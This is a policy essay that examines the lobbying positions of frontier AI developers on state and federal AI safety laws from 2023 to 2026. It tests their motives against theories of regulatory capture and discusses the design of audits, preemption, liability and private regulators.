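In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years, without putting any federal safety rules in their place. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

The proposal might also have limited lawsuits. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a memo opposing it, warned that it would block cases over fraud, injury and wrongful death. The proposal exempted general laws that treat AI in the same way as other systems with "comparable functions", but the memo argued that there may be no comparable system because AI usually replaces a person. This was the broadest reading of a clumsy text, by people who wanted to defeat it. But the text did list "civil liability" among the requirements that states could not impose, so there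 was a real risk that victims would be unable to sue.

Amodei opposed the freeze in the *New York Times* that June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". The *Financial Times* reported the same month that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the freeze. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House for something narrower, preemption of state laws on frontier model security. Altman told senators in May that complying with 50 different sets of rules would be difficult.

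A company that wanted strict, uniform rules had little reason to support the freeze, which offered uniformity but no strict rules. Google, Meta and Microsoft seem simply to have wanted less regulation. None of the five explanations is needed to account for this, since all five are reasons a company might ask for more regulation.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists a position from only one of the six developers, Anthropic. It also lists several trade groups against the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. They called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive and asked for 60 days to correct violations.

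The trade groups also objected to the exemption for developers with less than $500 million in revenue. They argued that small companies could build dangerous models too, and gave DeepSeek as an example. The exclusion explanation predicts this objection, but it came from opponents of the law, while Anthropic praised the exemption. The trade groups may have been sincere, since an expert group that Newsom convened after his veto had made the same point. They may also have known that a bill covering start-ups would be harder to pass.

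SB 53 gave Anthropic much of what it had sought in SB 1047, including frameworks written by developers themselves, no new regulator to judge those frameworks, and 15 days to report most incidents. The law left out Anthropic's proposal for shared liability after a catastrophe. A critic could fairly say that Anthropic got the law it wanted without the part that would have cost it the most, although Anthropic had not asked for that part to be left out.

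OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or agreed to federal testing. The request closely fits a wish for uniform rules, and it would have saved OpenAI work because the company had already done both. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

The sequence in New York was similar. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark of Anthropic said at the time that the company had no official position, but he expressed concern about broad definitions and the effect of large fines on smaller companies. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM founded, opposed the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million and brought the text closer to California's law. OpenAI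 and Anthropic welcomed the result in December.

By then the RAISE Act required little more of developers than SB 53 did, so they gave up little by supporting it. Their support fits the stability explanation because the two laws now had closely matching requirements. It also fits the avoidance explanation because the version they welcomed replaced a stricter one that had already passed.

### Illinois and Congress

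The companies disagreed most clearly in Illinois. OpenAI supported the liability shield in SB 3444, while Anthropic opposed it and backed SB 3261, which would have increased developers' liability. Munis reported that SB 3261 would also have created an incident reporting system, while SB 3444 had no means of enforcing its safety plans. OpenAI then endorsed SB 315, which a company concerned only about lawsuits would have had no reason to support because it has no liability shield.

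OpenAI's Lehane wrote on 15 July 2026, eight days before the FRONTIER Act was introduced in Congress, that the draft from Obernolte and Trahan was "a productive step forward" with many provisions worth supporting. He also wanted federal testing to prevent harm instead of "relying primarily on accountability afterward". This is almost the reverse of Anthropic's position in 2024. It could suggest that OpenAI prefers government inspection to jury trials, but prevention is also a sensible approach to disasters whose damages no company could pay.

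The FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), and none of the six developers is known to have endorsed the text as introduced. By September, Senate negotiators had a tougher draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their talks were the most likely route to a law that year, although senators disagreed about how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

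Anthropic's much weaker draft became public about a month later. Under the avoidance explanation, a developer offers a mild bill when a strict one is near, and the timing fits. But in June, before the Senate draft appeared, Anthropic had itself proposed a power to block models, so it was not simply reacting to pressure.

### The White House accord

Developers have been more willing to make voluntary commitments than to support binding laws. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for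 their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards. The accord's deadlines are still much earlier than the one in Illinois, where compulsory audits begin in 2028. The accord is voluntary, though, so a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment and White House displeasure but no fine.

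The accord fits the avoidance explanation better than the exclusion or equal-costs explanations. It puts no burden on newcomers, so it does not fit the exclusion explanation. It does bring together most of the leading rivals, as the equal-costs explanation would predict, but a developer that feared being undercut would want penalties. The industry had used voluntary promises against a binding law before. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce urged legislators to reject SB 1047 and pointed out that many of its members had signed voluntary commitments with the Biden White House.

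Signing is still weak evidence about any one company's motive. Refusing a president whose government buys AI systems and controls exports could be expensive, so a company might sign regardless of its views on regulation. After signing, Anthropic continued to ask for binding rules in Amodei's November essay, and a company that saw the accord as a substitute for legislation would not do that.

### Lobbying and election money

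OpenAI and Anthropic have quickly increased their spending on lobbying, but Meta still spends far more. Federal disclosures give these approximate totals:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.8 million | $3.0 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | $3.1 million |
| Meta | $19 million | $24 million | $26 million |

These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, including chips, government contracts and, for Meta, social media. They show how much access a company can buy, but not what it asks for.

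Election spending is more revealing, because donors choose candidates with known views. Much of it goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with a candidate. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. It supports a single national framework and opposes candidates who favour strict state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress.

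Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million on them, including $20 million in California.

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. An affiliated super PAC soon spent $450,000 supporting Bores. The gift is stronger evidence than a letter of endorsement, because Anthropic cannot get the money back and the gift antagonised people in power. But it was not a great sacrifice for Anthropic, which announced on the same day that it had raised $30 billion from investors, 1,500 times as much.

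The Brockmans' donations complicate OpenAI's record. Two months after OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act, a group funded partly by OpenAI's president was running advertisements against the act's sponsor. The couple donated their own money, and an executive may disagree with his company. But legislators deciding whether to propose a strict law will probably notice the advertisements more than the company's statement.

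### How well each explanation fits each company

| | Keeping competitors out | Stable rules | Protection from lawsuits | Equal safety costs | Avoiding stronger laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial, in 2023 | Good | Partial, until spring 2026 | Partial | Partial |
| Anthropic | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Partial |
| Google | Poor | Partial | Too little evidence | Too little evidence | Partial |
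| Meta | Poor | Partial | Partial | Poor | Partial |
| Microsoft | Partial, in 2023 | Partial | Too little evidence | Too little evidence | Too little evidence |
| xAI | Too little evidence | Poor | Poor | Partial | Poor |

OpenAI asked for national or matching rules in 2024, 2025 and 2026, while its views on licensing and liability changed. A desire for stable rules therefore explains more of its record than any other motive. The main weakness of this explanation is that OpenAI named no strict federal law it would accept until its June 2026 blueprint. It began to accept audits only after states had been proposing them for three years, which also fits a desire to avoid regulation.

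Anthropic supported rules in California and Illinois that applied to itself, opposed the proposed federal freeze on state AI laws, and asked for liability where others wanted less. The best explanation is that it wanted competitors to bear the same safety costs. A wish to exclude smaller competitors explains its record poorly, because it repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies. In 2024 it wanted the state agency to be allowed to raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The main exception is its 2026 framework, which would cover well-funded newcomers with little revenue.

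Google and Meta have mostly opposed binding rules and supported federal preemption of state laws. They may want uniform rules, but neither has backed a strict federal law, so the evidence is at least as consistent with their wanting weak rules. Meta's objections to liability in SB 1047 partly fit the explanation that developers want protection from lawsuits. However, a company that releases its model weights would object to that liability more than others, even if it did not want to avoid lawsuits in general.

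Microsoft's support for licensing in 2023 fits the theory that developers want regulation to exclude competitors, but the company has taken too few positions since then to show a pattern. xAI's scores depend almost entirely on Musk's support for SB 1047, a strict California bill that would have increased developers' liability. Musk was also in a bitter dispute with OpenAI at the time and may have enjoyed supporting a bill that OpenAI opposed.

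### How far a lobbying record can reveal motives

Trade groups often make the arguments that companies would rather not make themselves. OpenAI did not mention liability in its letter on SB 1047, but CCIA (2024) and other groups complained of "untenable liability risks" when they asked Newsom to veto the bill. A group's position is usually a compromise between its members, so it does not necessarily reflect each member's view. Google's silence on SB 53 may mean that the company agreed with CCIA, or that it disagreed but did not want to say so publicly.

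Companies also ask for different things in private than in public. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act while Altman was calling for regulation around the world. Anthropic's leaked draft was weaker than its published framework. Both requests became public only because someone released the documents, and there are probably others. Private requests are likely to be less flattering, so the public record probably makes developers look keener on regulation than they are.

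A single action can also fit several motives. OpenAI may have supported SB 315 because it wanted matching state laws, audits that bind its rivals, or a moderate bill in place of a harsher one. Most of these bills combine several provisions, and a company has to support or oppose the whole text. The amendments it requests are more informative because they show which provisions it would change. Anthropic's letter of July 2024 is unusually useful because it lists the amendments the company wanted, and no other developer has published a comparable list.

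## Can a rule that suits developers still serve the public?

A rule may be good for the public even if a developer supports it for selfish reasons. A restaurant chain may want food inspections because they reassure its customers, but the customers also get safer food. A legislature that rejected every rule an industry liked would lose many rules that benefit the public.

In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to American broadcasters. Existing stations gained because they faced fewer competitors, and scholars later treated the decision as a classic case of regulatory capture. But the Harvard professors David Moss and Daniel Carpenter report essentially no evidence of capture in the conclusion to their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Every major interest group, including listeners, supported the decision, so the stations had no need to exert improper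 influence.

A company's support for a rule can still be a warning, because the company usually understands the rule better than legislators do and may have helped to write it. Suppose legislators must choose between two audit rules that look equally good to them. A thorough audit would prevent $300 million of expected harm a year and cost developers $100 million. A light audit would prevent $60 million of harm and cost $50 million. After costs, the thorough audit is worth $200 million a year to society and the light one only $10 million. Developers know how little the light audit would uncover, and they lobby for it because it is cheaper. Their support should make legislators suspicious of the light audit, although it would still be slightly better than no audit.

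Legislators who refused to listen to companies would lose useful information. *Regulatory capture and quality* presents a formal model in which an industry can either lobby purely for its own benefit or produce information that also improves the rule. The industry produces more information when it has some hope of influencing the policymaker, so a policymaker whom nobody can influence is not always best for the public. Reiss (2012) argued that scholars should stop "name calling" and study when close ties between an industry and its regulator help or harm the public.

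### Carpenter's standard for showing capture

Carpenter and Moss thought that people diagnosed capture far too easily. They defined it as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, in terms definite enough that someone could show them to be wrong.
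2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

An industry's gain does not prove capture, because officials might have helped it by mistake or while pursuing another aim. A company's private hopes do not prove it either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss pointed out that it shows only what one interested observer expected the commission to do.

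Viscusi, the economist who studied the cotton dust standard, noted in 1992 that large textile firms no longer sought changes to it, and suggested that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss made a similar criticism of him, replying that a rule may also survive because the public likes it or because American laws are hard to change.

Capture can also be partial. If a rule's benefits are *B*, its costs are *K* and capture reduces its value by *C*, society is still better off with the rule as long as

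*B − K − C > 0*

Moss and Carpenter call capture weak when the rule still benefits society overall and strong when it leaves society worse off. In the audit example, *B − K* is $200 million for the thorough audit. Lobbying for the light audit reduces that to $10 million, a loss of $190 million, but the capture is weak because the net benefit is still positive. If the law also displaced state rules worth $30 million a year, society would be $20 million worse off and the capture would be strong. Strong capture justifies repealing or completely replacing a rule, but weak capture only justifies improving it.

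They also distinguish capture that keeps competitors out from "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken the rules that apply to them. They think corrosive capture is now probably more common.

### Was California's SB 53 a case of capture?

The public interest is hard to define for SB 53. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the intent of Congress's statutes as a benchmark. That helps when an agency strays from its statute, but it cannot show whether an industry captured the statute itself. Another possible benchmark is what elected officials wanted, but California's elected officials disagreed with each other. The legislature approved both SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047, and the governor vetoed SB 1047.

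Cost-benefit analysis is more helpful. The highest estimate of paperwork costs under New York's similar law was about $840,000 per developer in the first year, or $4.2 million for five developers. If SB 53 costs the same, it would be worth having if it cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster by 0.01 percentage points, which would prevent $5 million of expected harm. Nobody has measured whether publishing safety frameworks achieves this, but it seems plausible. SB 53 is therefore probably better than no law, which would rule out strong capture. It is much harder to say whether a stricter law would have been better.

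It is easier to show that policy moved towards the industry than that it moved away from the public interest. SB 53 has much lower fines than SB 1047 and drops its yearly audits and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. These changes were bad for the public only if the stricter provisions would have done more good than harm. Newsom's objection that SB 1047 might give people false confidence could have been right even though it suited the companies.

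Developers and their trade groups lobbied over both bills, but it is less clear how much this changed the result. Newsom's main stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 was that it ignored smaller models. This was not OpenAI's or Anthropic's main complaint, though he may have had other reasons he did not state.

The hardest thing to show is that companies knowingly pushed the law away from the public interest. In their public letters, they argued that their changes would make better law, and they may have believed it. Private documents might show otherwise. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases of capture.

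Companies lobbied and California's policy moved in their direction, but that does not establish capture. If there was capture, it was probably weak and corrosive. David Sacks made a very different charge, that Anthropic was using regulation to damage start-ups. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened SB 1047 but eventually leaned towards supporting the bill, so the companies that opposed it outright did more to prevent a stricter law.

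### Is AI especially easy to capture?

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety rules carry an unusually high risk of capture because the technology is complex, the stakes are high and a few companies hold most of the power. Captured rules could entrench those companies and create unjust barriers for smaller developers. Metcalf finds several proposals for reducing the risk inadequate and concludes that legislators should be cautious about how they make safety rules, even when their aims are good.

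These are good reasons to design the rules carefully, but weaker reasons to have fewer of them, because high stakes are also the main argument for regulating AI. Metcalf defines capture as the powerful using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. SB 53 fits that definition less well than a licensing system that excludes newcomers would, because it exempts small companies from its main duties.

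Complexity can also make a rule look captured when it is not. Moss and Carpenter describe a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which even officials who want only to serve the public favour the industry, because they depend on it for information. The resulting rule may still be better for the public than either a ban or no regulation.

AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* gives a more alarming account of what companies are already doing. It identifies 249 examples that fit known patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles published around four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. By Carpenter's standard, though, a pattern of influence does not establish capture unless it also made policy worse.

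### Who gives regulators their evidence?

An industry can capture an agency by overwhelming it with technical information that no one else can produce. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in the comments that people and organisations send to American federal agencies. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

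Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, but found no reliable difference. Of the 779 organisations that commented, 38 made 55% of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

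Tran and colleagues found little sign that industry captures agencies through public comments alone. This is reassuring about comments, but it is weaker evidence about frontier developers, because the business group includes every kind of company and companies can also influence officials in private meetings. The number of citations is also a poor measure of useful information, since a developer's unpublished test of its own model could matter more to an agency than twenty published articles, and no university could supply it.

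The study also calls civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen the choices open to officials, because these groups cite many kinds of source. But an advocate can also cite many kinds of source to support one conclusion. The researchers did not record which policies the comments favoured and could not test whether the evidence changed any rule.

### Five choices that decide who gains

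The details of a law often matter more than who supports it. A federal law can set a minimum, which lets states add stricter rules, or a maximum, which prevents them from doing so. Developers that want to avoid different rules in each state prefer a maximum, while critics fear depending on a single federal regulator that the industry might capture.

Research on capture gives some support to both sides. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed in 1999 that dividing oversight between several regulators can make it harder for an industry to collude with them. But Moss and Carpenter warn that if regulators lack expertise, dividing the work can make each one more dependent on the industry. Congress could avoid much of this conflict by setting one national standard and letting state attorneys general enforce it, as it did for children's online privacy. Developers would have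 one set of rules, and states could enforce them even if the federal agency did not.

Developers planning data centres have a reason to dislike preemption that expires after three years, as in the draft Great American AI Act. Critics worry more about being stuck with a weak law. If Congress has a 20% chance each year of passing a new AI law, it has a 51% chance of passing none in three years. Permanent preemption would leave the states powerless during those years and afterwards. If preemption expires, developers have to go back to Congress and offer something in return for renewal. The safety duties should not expire on the same date, because developers could then escape them by blocking a new law.

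Another choice is whether to let an agency update the standards. Critics fear that fixed standards will soon be out of date, but developers worry that officials could be unpredictable or hostile. An agency that can strengthen a standard can usually weaken it too. Dickinson adds that rulemaking has become so slow that agencies often issue informal guidance instead, which is less open to public scrutiny.

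But procedure also protects the public. Public comment gives watchdog groups a chance to object, and courts can strike down a rule with little evidence behind it. Courts can step in only after an agency has acted and someone with the right to sue has challenged it. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, in a chapter that Moss and Carpenter summarise, therefore wanted the White House office that reviews regulations to also examine agencies' failures to act. That would be useful for AI, where a captured agency could help developers by leaving an old standard in place.

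Developers want to choose their own evaluators because evaluators see trade secrets and need skills few people have. Critics such as Bullock expect this to make evaluators lenient. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

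Legislators could do much the same for AI by charging developers a fee and having an agency assign the evaluators. Checking the evaluators' work would be harder than measuring a chimney's smoke a second time, because evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. The choice of tests also matters. According to Khan's analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's blueprint would have the federal evaluator develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. The evaluator needs their help, but outside researchers should be able to examine the methods too.

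The last choice is whether victims can still sue. Developers that seek a compliance defence do not want a jury to judge their decisions again. Critics reply that lawsuits are most valuable when the rules are weak, and that an industry cannot prevent them by capturing an agency. Because catastrophe claims are hard to win, preserving the right to sue costs a careful developer relatively little. Legislators should therefore be wary of a developer that will support safety rules only if that right is removed.

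### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University would give much of the regulator's work to private companies. Under her plan, developed with Jack Clark of Anthropic, the government decides what results it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer covered by the plan must hire one of these regulators and obey its requirements. The plan resembles Dean Ball's, but it is compulsory and does not rely on protecting developers from lawsuits.

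*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) gives biological weapons as an example. Government might require that a model give terrorists no more help in developing such a weapon than existing tools do. The private regulators would then invent the tests and safeguards to meet that goal. Hadfield argues that government cannot write these technical requirements itself, because the companies hold most of the knowledge and the science of testing AI is immature. Competing regulators could attract investment and develop better methods.

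Private regulation already exists in finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve those rules. But the Authority has no competitors, so it is not a test of competition between private regulators, the part of Hadfield's plan that worries critics most.

One objection is that developers will hire the most lenient regulator. Hadfield accepts that private regulators will want to please their customers, but argues that a regulator that fails to meet the government's goals will lose its licence and, with it, all its business. Government can credibly threaten this because other regulators could take over the customers. Rivals also have a reason to expose a regulator that misleads officials. She thinks private regulators are probably no more likely to be captured than public ones,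 which face political pressure and often lack expertise.

The threat of losing its licence deters a regulator only if lax oversight is likely enough to be detected. Suppose a regulator can earn an extra $10 million a year by going easy on developers, and losing its licence would cost it $100 million. Leniency is profitable if the yearly chance of losing the licence is below 10%. For common failures, such as car accidents or biased hiring decisions, officials can collect statistics and catch a lax regulator fairly quickly.

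Catastrophes are too rare for officials to judge a regulator by results alone. Suppose the government wants each developer's yearly risk of a disaster to be at most 0.1%, but a lax regulator lets its two clients run a risk of 1% each. There is still a 90% chance that neither will have a disaster in five years, so officials who looked only at results would probably see nothing wrong.

Officials would therefore have to check the regulators' methods, for example by testing whether each one can find a dangerous ability hidden in a model. They could also assign regulators to developers at random, as in Gujarat, but that would remove much of the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. Hadfield expects that government would have fewer private regulators to oversee than it has companies. This may be true for AI in general, but there are only about five frontier developers, so overseeing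 several private regulators might be no easier than inspecting the developers directly.
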